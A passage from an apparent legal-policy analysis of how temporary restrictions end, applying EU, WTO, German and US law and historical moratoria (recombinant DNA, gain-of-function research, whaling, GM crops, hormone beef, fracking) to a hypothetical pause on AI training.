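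Legislators can avoid some of this difficulty by writing the link to the evidence into the restriction. An opinion published by BAILII, in a case about the manganese-based fuel additive MMT, quotes an EU rule of this kind. The rule limited manganese in fuel to 6 milligrams per litre from 2011 and 2 milligrams from 2014, pending a method for testing the additive's risks. It required a report by the end of 2012, and then a revision of the limit based on the test results. The limit could be reduced to zero if a risk assessment justified it, and raised only on the same condition. Because the limit would tighten in 2014 even if the research ran late, manufacturers had a strong interest in seeing the tests finished, though the authority responsible for the tests had less to lose from delay.

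### The neonicotinoid restrictions

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that spread through a growing plant and can reach bees in its pollen and nectar. In May 2013, after EFSA had identified risks to bees and gaps in the data, the Commission restricted three of them: clothianidin, imidacloprid and thiamethoxam. Implementing Regulation 485/2013 banned their use on many crops that attract bees, such as oilseed rape and sunflowers, but still allowed some uses, including on winter cereals. The restrictions had no expiry date, but the Commission committed in the preamble to beginning a review of new scientific information within two years.

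EFSA opened a call for data in May 2015, just within the two-year deadline. In February 2018 it published its conclusions, finding that most uses of the three substances posed a risk to honeybees or wild bees. In May 2018 the Commission banned all uses except those in permanent greenhouses. The Commission had committed only to starting a review within two years, and it took five years to reach a new decision.

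That delay would have done harm whichever way the evidence pointed. If the substances had proved safe, farmers would have gone without them for years longer than necessary. In fact, the evidence pointed to more danger, and bees had remained exposed through the uses that the 2013 rules still allowed. A review that starts on time but has no deadline for a decision can prolong a restriction that is too weak or too strict.

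Bayer, which makes two of the substances, and Syngenta, which makes the third, challenged the 2013 restrictions. In *Bayer CropScience* the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled in May 2018 that the Commission must show that an approved substance no longer meets the conditions for approval. It found that the Commission had done so, since precaution allowed it to act on serious doubts before the science was settled. The Court of Justice dismissed Bayer's appeal in 2021. It held that the Commission need not postpone precautionary measures merely because studies under way might call the existing data into question. Otherwise a company could delay a restriction by always having another study in progress.

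On the same day in 2018, the General Court struck down most of the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, because the Commission had not assessed the effects of acting and of not acting. The Commission's own Communication calls for this assessment, and the Court enforced that requirement, so the Communication has some legal force against the Commission.

### How consistent the EU has been

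Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined whether EU law follows the Communication in practice. They found the phrase "precautionary principle" in 113 directives, regulations and decisions and in 109 judgments in the EU's legal database. From these they chose 15 cases: four directives, four regulations, three regulatory decisions and four judgments in disputes between member states and the Commission. They looked at how severe the possible harm was, how much evidence the authority required, and what action it took, including any provision for review. They rated each application of the principle from weak to strong, where a strong application acts on less evidence and tends towards prohibition.

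Three of the eight pieces of legislation were rated strong, three moderate and two weak. The directive on releasing GM organisms was rated strong because it requires producers to show through field tests that their products are safe. The General Food Law was rated moderate, and the rules on food flavourings weak. Five of the seven regulatory decisions and judgments were rated weak, usually because the authority or court demanded firm evidence of harm. The clearest exception was the 1996 ban on British beef, which the Court upheld even though the link between BSE and human disease was uncertain.

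Garnett and Parsons conclude that legislators have not followed the guidance consistently, while the courts have been steadier. Their evidence is modest. They chose the cases for what they might illustrate, so their counts cannot be generalised to EU law as a whole. None of the four judgments was purely environmental. Syngenta funded the research, although the paper states that the views are the authors' own. Some of the variation may be reasonable. Under the earlier formula, a deadly disease in beef should require less proof than added vitamins in breakfast cereal, and Garnett and Parsons observed that authorities did require less evidence where the threat to human health was severe.

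Garnett and Parsons found that several of the laws called for re-examination when new evidence appeared, but they found no guidance in any of the cases on which conditions justify it or who must produce the evidence for a risk assessment. *Staebelow*, which was not in their sample, partly answers the first question by requiring authorities to act when new information changes the perceived risk or reveals a less restrictive way to contain it. The Communication allows but does not require a measure to assign responsibility for producing the evidence, so a legislature can adopt a provisional restriction without making anyone responsible for the research.

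## Which rules would bind an AI pause, and who could enforce them

The rulings described so far concern food, crops, cattle and pesticides, but an AI pause would come under other rules, which depend on where a government imposes it and whom it affects. No court appears to have ruled on a compulsory pause in AI training, so lawyers would have to argue from cases about online betting, building plots beside a lake, rent control and a nuclear reactor.

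### Product rules that outlive their reasons

For manufactured goods, the WTO rule closest to Article 5.7 is Article 2.3 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* (TBT Agreement), which covers compulsory product rules outside the SPS Agreement's field. Governments may not keep such rules once the "circumstances or objectives giving rise to their adoption" no longer exist, or if they could deal with the changed circumstances in a way that restricts trade less. A restriction could therefore become unlawful because the danger had gone, or because someone had found a milder way to control it, much as in *Staebelow*.

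The WTO's TBT Agreement allows a government to act without sufficient scientific evidence. Under Article 2.2, a rule may restrict trade no more than necessary for a legitimate objective, such as national security or human safety. Available scientific information is one of several factors to consider in assessing the risk. Article 2.3 does not require research or set a review date.

If a legislature restricts AI models because nobody can test for the danger, and nobody then develops a test, the circumstances behind the restriction still exist. The government would lose its right to the restriction under Article 5.7 by neglecting the research, but the same neglect might help it keep the restriction under Article 2.3.

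Other governments can at least ask a member to justify a product rule that may significantly affect trade. Article 2.5 requires the member to respond, and the justification has to cover Article 2.3. Article 2.5 does not require the member to re-examine the rule, but a government with no recent evidence would find it hard to write the justification.

The TBT Agreement might not cover the imaginary statute, because it applies to rules on product characteristics and related production methods. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the Appellate Body held that a ban on products containing asbestos was such a rule, but suggested that a ban on asbestos fibres alone might not be. A law barring cars from containing a model trained with more than 10^27 operations would probably count, but a ban on the training itself is harder to describe as a rule about a product.

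### Whether an AI model is a good or a service

A model built into a car or a phone crosses the border as part of a good. But most customers use a frontier model by sending text to the developer's data centre and receiving a reply, which looks like a service. A model that customers download and run themselves is harder to classify. WTO members have been discussing how to classify software delivered over the internet since 1998, but have not agreed. If a law affects both goods and services, the government may have to comply with the WTO rules for both.

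The classification matters because the WTO's General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) has no counterpart to Article 2.3. Many GATS limits apply only in sectors that a government has promised to open. A government that has promised full access to its market may not cap the number of suppliers or the amount they supply. In 2005 the Appellate Body treated an American ban on online betting as a quota of zero. By that reasoning, a moratorium on new licences could be a zero quota for foreign suppliers that do not already have a licence.

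A restriction on goods may therefore be lawful when a government adopts it and become unlawful once the reasons for it no longer apply. A restriction on services may be unlawful from the start if it breaks a promise the government made, while a government that made no promise may face no comparable rule about when to end it. Many members, including the United States and the EU, made broad promises on computer services in the 1990s. Nobody has tested whether these promises cover training AI models or selling access to them.

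GATS requires governments to provide a tribunal or procedure that can promptly review administrative decisions when an affected service supplier asks. A foreign developer could request a review if an official refused it a licence. This review would probably not help against a moratorium enacted by the legislature, since that is not an administrative decision.

### Safety and security exceptions

A government whose restriction broke these rules could still invoke an exception. GATS and the WTO's general agreement on goods (GATT) both permit measures necessary to protect human life or health, provided the government does not discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism as safety. Tribunals ask, among other things, whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The exception has no time limit, but it may become harder to rely on if researchers develop a reliable test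 for dangerous models, because a government could then require the test instead of banning the models.

The security exceptions give governments more freedom. A government may take action that it considers necessary for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as war or another emergency in international relations. Russia argued that a panel could not review its use of this exception. The panel disagreed in 2019, leaving the judgement of necessity largely to the government but checking for itself whether an emergency existed. In 2022, panels rejected the American security defence of steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency.

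A government might persuade a panel that a hostile state was about to steal a powerful model. A domestic company losing control of its own model could also be serious, but it is less obviously an emergency in *international relations*.

### Why a trade ruling might come too late

Only governments can bring WTO cases, so an AI developer would have to persuade one to act for it. The government might decline, perhaps because it wanted the same restriction itself. It would also need a trade interest, and a ban that covers only training within a country has little effect on imports. Developers could avoid such a ban by training abroad and selling the models in that country. Banning those sales too would close this gap, but it would give foreign governments a much clearer reason to complain.

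A one-year pause would probably lapse before any WTO ruling against it took effect. The parties normally have 60 days to negotiate before one can request a panel, and the panel is supposed to report within six to nine months but often takes longer. A losing government can then block the ruling by appealing, because the Appellate Body has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019, when it fell below the three members it needs for a case. Some WTO members, including the EU and China but not the United States, have agreed to use arbitration instead. WTO remedies also generally do not compensate for past losses, so trade law is a more realistic limit on a pause that governments keep renewing.

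### Provisional restrictions under the EU's AI Act

The EU has a faster procedure in its AI Act, the 2024 law that regulates AI across the Union. *Article 79*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, describes how a national authority can take a risky AI system off the market. If the authority has sufficient reason to think that a system threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the operator has at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must provisionally restrict or prohibit the system.

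The authority must notify the Commission and the other member states of the restriction and how long it will last. If nobody objects within three months, the law treats the restriction as justified. If another member state's authority objects, or the Commission thinks the restriction breaks EU law, the Commission must decide whether it is justified. The European Commission's *Article 81* gives it six months from the original notice, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves the Commission about three months. If it finds the restriction justified, all member states must take similar action. Otherwise the first state must withdraw it. For practices that the Act prohibits, the three-month period falls to 30 days and the six-month period to 60.

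These restrictions are provisional in a different sense from those under Article 5.7, because the authority is waiting for other governments to respond, not necessarily for scientific evidence. The restriction depends on a breach of the Act, which the authority claims to have already established. Once three months have passed without an objection, Articles 79 and 81 do not require anyone to review the restriction again. The authority must state how long it will last, but the articles set no maximum.

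Article 82 sets out a different procedure, for high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. Its purpose, according to a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024), is adequate and timely enforcement against risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This procedure is closer to precaution because it does not require a breach of the Act, but it too requires an authority to find that a particular system presents a risk.

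None of these procedures would let a member state stop training runs, because they concern systems on the market or in use, and the Act generally does not apply to research and development before that point. According to its first recital, the Act also prevents member states from restricting the development of AI systems unless it authorises them to. A country that adopted its own pause might argue that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. No court has decided whether that argument would succeed.

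### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text published by the Council of the European Union (2026) leaves Articles 79 to 81 unchanged, but changes who can use them against the largest developers. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has exclusive responsibility for most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A chatbot from the company that trained its model is one example. Exceptions include systems in regulated products and in critical infrastructure.

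A national authority can no longer start the Article 79 procedure itself for such a chatbot, but it can send the AI Office a reasoned request. The office then has up to four months to announce whether it will act. If the office restricted the system, the Commission would be judging a restriction by one of its own departments, so it is unclear how objections from other governments would work.

The Omnibus also contains something closer to a review clause. During an investigation, a company can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them binding and close the case. It may later reopen the case, on request or on its own initiative, if any of the facts behind its decision have materially changed. So a company that had agreed not to release a system could ask the office to reconsider after new safety tests, but the office would not have to do so.

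### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, where necessary and appropriate, request that a provider restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU. The article does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal, although a court might well expect some comparable basis.

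The article sets no maximum length for a restriction and no date for reviewing it. Providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, according to a recital in Springlex's copy of the Act. That law normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts. In an emergency the authority may act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. That review happens only once, so it would not ensure that a long restriction reflects later evidence.

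Article 93 refers to "requests", but a provider that ignores one risks a fine. If the Commission asked a company to withdraw a model, the company would probably argue that the request was a binding act it could challenge immediately. The courts have not yet ruled on this.

### An annual review that looks for gaps

The AI Act requires regular reviews of the law as a whole rather than of individual restrictions. *Article 112* requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 and the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. The Commission must also report on enforcement arrangements and several other matters by August 2028, and on the whole regulation by August 2029, and repeat both reports every four years. The annual assessments continue only while the Commission has delegated power to amend parts of the Act, including Annex III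 but not Article 5. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically every five years unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The first annual assessment under the Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, was slow. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) is dated 20 May 2026. The Commission examined 3,791 incidents from a database that draws mainly on news coverage, but it included only those reported up to 31 May 2025, so the most recent reports were almost a year old when it published its findings. Most governments the Commission consulted saw no need to change the lists, largely because they had little experience of enforcing them.

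The assessment found that no prohibition clearly covered systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Legislators were already negotiating the Omnibus, and it added prohibitions on both that apply from December 2026. One government suggested also prohibiting AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. The Commission thought existing law seemed to cover that risk but marked the idea for further monitoring.

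The method would be less useful for ending a prohibition. To decide whether to add one, the Commission asks whether new harmful practices have appeared that Article 5 does not cover, and whether other EU law leaves them unregulated. It did not set out a test for deciding that an existing prohibition is no longer needed, and only new legislation can remove one.

The procedure for removing a use from Annex III of the EU AI Act is clearer. The Commission can remove a use if it shows that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removal would not lower the overall level of protection. Parliament or the Council then has three months to object, which can be extended by another three. The EU could ease an AI pause more quickly if the pause were in a similar annex than if it were among the prohibitions in Article 5.

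### Suing over a late or outdated rule

A company can ask the EU courts to annul a decision addressed to it, but generally has only two months to sue. This helps a company that thinks the Commission was wrong from the start, but is of little use to one that accepts the original decision and, three years later, thinks the evidence has changed. A company that wants to challenge a general law also has to show that the law affects it individually, a requirement the courts interpret strictly.

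The action for failure to act looks better suited to an overdue review. The claimant first calls on the institution to act, waits two months, and can then sue if the institution has not taken a position. Sweden won such a case against the Commission. An EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying substances that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and argued that it had to finish an impact assessment first. In December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law, because the duty was clear and the deadline did not depend on that assessment. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017.

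A government could probably use the same argument if the Commission missed a deadline in Article 112. The duty from *Staebelow* to adapt rules to new evidence would be harder to enforce, because it has no deadline and leaves much to the Commission's judgement. Even a successful claim over a missed report would produce only the report and leave the restriction in force.

Companies have less access to this action than governments because they can bring it only over a failure to address a binding act to them. They are often better off challenging the restriction in a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the EU rule is valid. Staebelow's case reached the Court this way, four years after the mad cow disease test that led to it.

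### Germany's duty to correct a law

German constitutional law places a duty to reconsider on the legislature itself. In the 1970s a farmer challenged the licence for a fast breeder reactor, a new type of nuclear plant, near his land at Kalkar. The court hearing his case asked the Federal Constitutional Court whether the Atomic Energy Act was still an adequate legal basis for such reactors.

The Constitutional Court upheld the act in August 1978. It said legislators could not be expected to rule out every conceivable danger from a technology, since almost nothing could then be licensed. But if developments they could not foresee seriously undermine the basis of their decision, the constitution may oblige them to reconsider it.

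The Kalkar decision concerned a law that permitted a dangerous activity, so the worry was that new evidence would show more danger. The court has applied similar reasoning to laws that restrict companies. In 1979 it upheld a law that gave employees almost equal power on the supervisory boards of large firms. The legislature had relied on a defensible forecast of the law's effects, and the court expected it to correct the law if the forecast proved wrong.

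A 2021 ruling on pandemic restrictions comes closest to Article 5.7. The court upheld curfews and limits on private meetings although the science was uncertain. It added that the legislature's freedom can narrow the longer a restriction lasts, because legislators can rely less on their first uncertain forecasts if they could have obtained better knowledge. A German legislature would therefore find it difficult to defend a long AI pause if it had commissioned no research.

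A German state government or a quarter of the members of the federal parliament can ask the Constitutional Court to review a federal law. Companies can challenge a statute directly only within a year after it takes effect, but they can raise the matter later if, for example, an official refuses them a licence. The court usually gives legislators considerable time to learn and respond, so their duty to do so is likely to matter only after clear neglect. The duty would apply most directly to a pause in German law, but EU law may leave Germany little room to adopt one.

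### Who may order a pause in the United States

An American president or agency needs authority from the Constitution or Congress to order a pause. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, because no statute allowed it. Agencies face the same problem when they stretch an old statute to cover a new emergency.

In 2020, during the pandemic, Congress banned many evictions for 120 days. After the ban lapsed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention imposed its own, relying on a 1944 disease-control law that mentions measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. In August 2021 the Supreme Court allowed landlords to resume evictions while the litigation continued, and held that Congress would have to specifically authorise the ban for it to continue. An agency that used a general statute on trade or defence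 production to stop AI training would probably meet the same objection.

If Congress authorised an agency to impose a pause, affected companies could petition the agency to amend or repeal it and sue if the agency refused. Courts review such refusals but defer considerably to the agency. They can also order an agency to carry out a specific duty that it has unlawfully delayed. A statute that required the agency to complete a review by a stated date would therefore be much easier to enforce than one that required it only to keep the evidence in mind. If Congress wrote the pause into the statute and gave no agency power over it, companies would have no agency rule to petition against.

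### When a moratorium becomes a taking

The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A regulation can count as a taking if it restricts property severely enough, so a developer might demand compensation for a pause. The leading case on temporary restrictions is the US Supreme Court's *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002).

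Building around Lake Tahoe was sending nutrients into the lake, feeding algae that clouded the water. The regional agency was supposed to set environmental standards and then adopt a land-use plan by June 1983. When it realised it would miss its deadlines, it imposed a moratorium in August 1981 on building in sensitive areas until the plan was ready. A stricter moratorium followed, and together the two lasted 32 months. Owners of empty lots claimed that a ban on all economic use of their land was automatically a taking, however briefly it lasted.

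The Court rejected this by six votes to three. It reasoned that a temporary ban cannot make land worthless, because the land recovers its value when the ban ends. It also worried that if officials had to pay for every month of study, they might rush the plan or abandon moratoria, and owners would hurry to build before a plan existed. The Court acknowledged that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism", but the trial court had found that 32 months was not unreasonable here. The Court said that duration is an important factor, to be weighed with others such as the economic loss and what the owners could reasonably have expected when they invested.

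In his dissent, Chief Justice Rehnquist included the time after the moratoria, when a court order kept the owners from building until 1987, and put their wait at almost six years. He pointed out that an earlier "permanent" ban, for which the Court had required compensation, lasted less than two years. Owners cannot know in advance whether a temporary ban will end on time, and the length of the wait matters more to them than whether the ban is called temporary.

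Developers seem to have a weak claim to automatic compensation under the hypothetical AI pause, because they could still use their data centres to run existing models and train smaller ones, and their property would keep much of its value. The Court has also suggested that owners of business equipment should expect more regulation than owners of land.

The argument that property regains its value when a moratorium ends fits chips less well than land. The average owner at Tahoe waited 25 years between buying a lot and building on it, so the 32-month moratorium took up about a tenth of that time. If chips are useful for five years, a one-year pause uses up a fifth of their life, and they are worth less at the end. A company that had bought them solely for a banned training run might have a credible claim. The Tahoe owners also tried to argue that the government was imposing one moratorium after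 another, but the Court did not consider this, so it is less certain how a court would treat a pause that a legislature keeps renewing.

A developer that won its claim would receive money, but the pause could continue. The win would not require anyone to review the evidence, although a government that had to pay for each additional year would have a reason to do so.

### Laws that outlive their emergency

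A challenge based on the US Supreme Court's *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924) could end a restriction altogether. Rents in Washington rose during the First World War as many people moved there to work for the government, and in 1919 Congress set up a commission to control them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Block v. Hirsh* in 1921, noting that the law was due to end after two years. A time limit could help justify an emergency measure that the Constitution would not allow permanently.

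Congress extended the law twice, and in May 1922 it declared that the emergency still existed. That August the commission cut the rents at the Chastleton apartment house, and the owners argued that the emergency had ended. Justice Holmes accepted that courts should respect what legislators declare about present facts, but held that courts need not ignore an obvious mistake. He wrote that a declaration about the future was "no more than prophecy". A law that depends on an emergency can therefore stop operating when the emergency ends, even if the legislature has not repealed it.

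Holmes wrote that, on publicly known facts, the law had ceased to operate by the time of the ruling. But the dispute concerned rents in 1922, so he sent the case back for a lower court to establish what conditions had been then. The ruling came on 21 April 1924, a month before the law was due to expire.

Developers could make a similar argument if a statute justified an AI pause by the lack of reliable tests and such tests later appeared. If the legislature's stated reasons named the missing evidence, a court could check whether someone had supplied it, but if they cited only the dangers of advanced AI, there might be no specific fact that a developer could prove had changed.

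*Chastleton* is old, and American courts have since become far more deferential to economic legislation, although the Supreme Court repeated the principle in 1938 in a case that helped establish that deference. A judge today would probably uphold the pause if any reasonable legislator could still believe it necessary, which would be easy to show while experts disagree about AI. The developer would also have to prove that the gap in the evidence had closed. If new tests closed it by revealing a serious danger, the original reason for the pause would no longer apply, but the danger itself would give Congress a stronger reason to keep the pause in place.

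### Free speech and the licensing of models

Courts would require more justification if they regarded training a model as speech. Several American appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected expression, and developers could argue that training or publishing a model deserves the same protection. The government would reply that it is regulating the model's capabilities and the computing power used to train it, regardless of what the model expresses. If a court accepted this, it would probably apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the restriction serves an important interest and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

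Courts have not settled whether even a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide declined to hold, at that stage of the case, that a chatbot's output was speech. Training is further from expression, because a training run communicates nothing until somebody uses the model.

The free-speech argument could be stronger against the licensing moratorium than against the pause. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for licensing films because it did not ensure that the censor would decide quickly or that a court would promptly review a refusal. If judges treated a licence to publish a model like a licence to show a film, the authority could not leave applications undecided for a year while it waited for better evidence.

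## What became of earlier temporary bans

Earlier restrictions on genetic experiments, dangerous viruses, whaling, crops, beef and shale gas show how exit conditions have worked in practice. These six cases are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often temporary bans succeed. They may also exaggerate the trouble such bans run into, because people write less about bans that end quietly on schedule.

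### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Several groups planned to copy the combined DNA inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter signed by eleven scientists, asked researchers everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. The first could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The second joined DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated.

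They wanted the halt to last until scientists had evaluated the hazards better or had found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They named no end date, but asked for an international meeting early the following year. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee to oversee experiments on the hazards. The halt had no legal force, and many scientists protested. Everyone still observed it, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

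About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide whether the halt should end. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the hazards of the experiments had proved extremely difficult to evaluate. Scientists knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survived outside the lab, and even less about whether the new DNA would help them do so.

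The participants agreed to resume most of the work anyway, because they thought they could contain it. They sorted experiments into four levels of risk and set precautions for each, from laboratory coats to air locks and showers. For riskier work, researchers would also use bacteria too weak to multiply outside the laboratory. Some of these bacteria did not exist yet, and scientists would have to test them rigorously before relying on them. The conference kept the halt on work with DNA from highly dangerous organisms, toxin genes, and cultures of more than 10 litres that could make harmful products.

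The halt on most experiments therefore ended after about seven months, although the research on the hazards had barely begun. The scientists called their risk ratings interim and wanted annual workshops to revise them. They also noticed that the molecular biologists who built the new molecules did not generally study how bacteria survive in nature, so the missing research would require somebody to bring them together with scientists who did.

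NIH turned the conference's approach into guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as evidence accumulated. In one set of experiments reported in 1979, NIH researchers fed mice bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, and the mice did not become infected. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the halt. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them after nearly 50 years with a policy that covers all biohazards but has fewer requirements for low-risk work.

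### Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 and since 2025

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. In October 2014, after accidents at American laboratories that had not involved such research, the U.S. Government (2014) stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It also encouraged scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily.

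The pause would end when the government adopted a new policy on such research. Officials expected to receive recommendations within six months and to write the policy in another three. An agency head could exempt research that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to run the review, and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific spent eight months studying the risks and benefits. Gryphon's principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), explained to the board in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* that the study compared modified viruses with natural ones. It could therefore show how much risk an experiment added, but somebody still had to decide whether that risk was acceptable.

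The NSABB finalised its advice in May 2016, 19 months into the pause. Its *Meeting Summary* (2016) records the board's finding that only a small subset of gain-of-function research was risky enough to need more oversight. This was work likely to produce a highly virulent pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people. The board considered banning particular types of study, but preferred to have a panel weigh each proposal before the government funded it.

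The government took another 19 months to finish the policy. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) lifted the pause, which had lasted more than three years, on 19 December 2017, the day the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued its new framework. The framework largely used the board's definition of dangerous work and required the additional review the board had recommended.

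The 2014 pause on funding high-risk virus research affected more than the 21 projects reported in Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told the board that many researchers had stopped work because they were unsure whether the pause applied to them. By 2024, HHS listed only three projects that had needed the new review, and two of these already had funding when officials decided that the pause applied to them.

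On 5 May 2025, the White House executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) blamed the previous administration for lax oversight and told officials to begin a new suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The suspension would last "at least until" the government completed a new policy, which was due within 120 days. The order did not commission a new study of the risks. It also stated that nobody could enforce it against the government in court, so scientists whose projects were suspended could not use it to enforce the deadline.

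Officials issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, but the suspension did not end. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) extends it until agencies have published guidance and set up an independent review body. The review body is due within 90 days. The policy gives agencies 120 days for the guidance in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses 120 days, which would put the guidance in mid-November.

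For some projects, the suspension will become a permanent ban on federal funding, because agencies may not fund any experiment that the review body concludes is dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House must review the policy at least every four years. The ban covers any biological agent, while the 2014 pause covered three kinds of virus. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them related to tuberculosis. Critics object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict because its wording is so uncertain.

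### Whaling since 1982

By the 1970s whalers had hunted several species close to extinction, and scientists could not reliably estimate how many whales of other species could safely be caught. In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits, voted by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, to reduce all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. The Commission's Scientific Committee had not asked for this, and ten years earlier it had advised that a ban on hunting every species had no scientific justification.

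The Commission promised to keep the ban under review on the best scientific advice. By 1990 at the latest, it would assess how the ban had affected whale stocks and "consider modification" of the zero limits. It did not set an end date for the ban or specify how many whales there would have to be before hunting could resume.

The Scientific Committee had completed only part of the assessment by 1990, but it later produced a test for when hunting could resume, which the 1982 decision lacked. Five teams designed competing rules for setting catch limits and tested them in computer simulations covering a century of whaling. They used faulty population counts and incomplete catch records in the simulations to see which rule still protected the whales. The winning rule needs only past catches and estimates of current numbers. It allows no hunting of a stock that has fallen below 54% of its size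 before whaling.

The committee unanimously recommended the rule, but the Commission did not adopt it at its 1993 meeting, and the committee's chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest. In 1994 the Commission accepted the rule but decided not to use it until members had agreed on a system of inspection. It had good reason to require inspection, since Soviet whalers had secretly killed tens of thousands more whales than they reported. But talks on inspection reached an impasse in 2006, and the catch limits are still zero.

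Whaling continued in several countries anyway. The treaty lets a government opt out of a new rule by objecting in time. Norway did so and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the Commission, rejoined with a reservation and resumed in 2006. Japan kept whaling under a clause that permits killing whales for research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme was not "for purposes of scientific research". Japan left the Commission in 2019 and now hunts whales commercially in its own waters.

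### Switzerland's moratorium on GM crops

In November 2005, 55.7% of Swiss voters backed an initiative for a five-year moratorium on genetically modified plants and animals in farming. The campaign drew on doubts about safety, but also on consumers' dislike of GM food and farmers' hopes of selling their produce as GM-free. The initiative added the moratorium to the constitution with an exact end date in November 2010. Scientists could still run field trials during the moratorium, so it did not prevent research that might lead to its being lifted.

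The government commissioned a national research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of GM plants, with a budget of 12 million francs. The research began in 2007 and was not due to finish until after the moratorium ended, so Parliament extended the moratorium by three years to wait for the results. This is how a provisional measure is supposed to work, although it was foreseeable in 2005 that five years would be too short.

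The programme published its conclusions in August 2012. Its researchers found no evidence that genetic modification itself harmed health or the environment, but they expected the GM crops then available to bring Swiss farmers little economic benefit. In December 2012 Parliament extended the moratorium again, to the end of 2017. Later extensions moved the end date to 2021, then 2025, then 2030.

In 2016 the government tried to prepare for an end to the moratorium by proposing rules for growing GM and ordinary crops near each other. It also proposed another extension. Parliament accepted the extension but rejected the rules. The lack of such rules remained a reason for keeping the moratorium, much as the lack of an inspection system kept whaling limits at zero.

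### Europe's provisional hormone ban

European governments began restricting growth hormones in cattle after Italian authorities found a synthetic oestrogen in veal baby food in 1980. The 2003 directive made the ban on five of these hormones provisional and required the Commission to seek more complete information, review the ban regularly and propose any necessary changes. It set no date for a review and did not specify what findings would lead the Commission to propose lifting the ban.

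In 2007 the European Food Safety Authority examined the studies published since the earlier assessments and found no reason to revise those assessments. The review left the gaps in the evidence largely unchanged, and the ban continued.

The 2008 appeal ruling did not decide whether the ban was lawful, and the EU and the United States settled their dispute the following year. The EU opened a duty-free quota for beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States lifted its retaliatory tariffs in stages. In 2019 the EU reserved up to 35,000 tonnes of the 45,000-tonne quota for American producers. The United States had pushed hardest for better evidence but now had less reason to demand it. After more than 20 years, the ban on the five hormones is still provisional.

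### England's fracking moratorium

England had already paused fracking once, after tremors near Blackpool in 2011. Ministers lifted that pause in December 2012 but required operators to stop pumping after any tremor of magnitude 0.5 or more. In August 2019, a tremor of magnitude 2.9 struck a site near Blackpool after the company had already stopped pumping. Following the rule therefore did not always prevent larger tremors, which was one reason for the moratorium that November.

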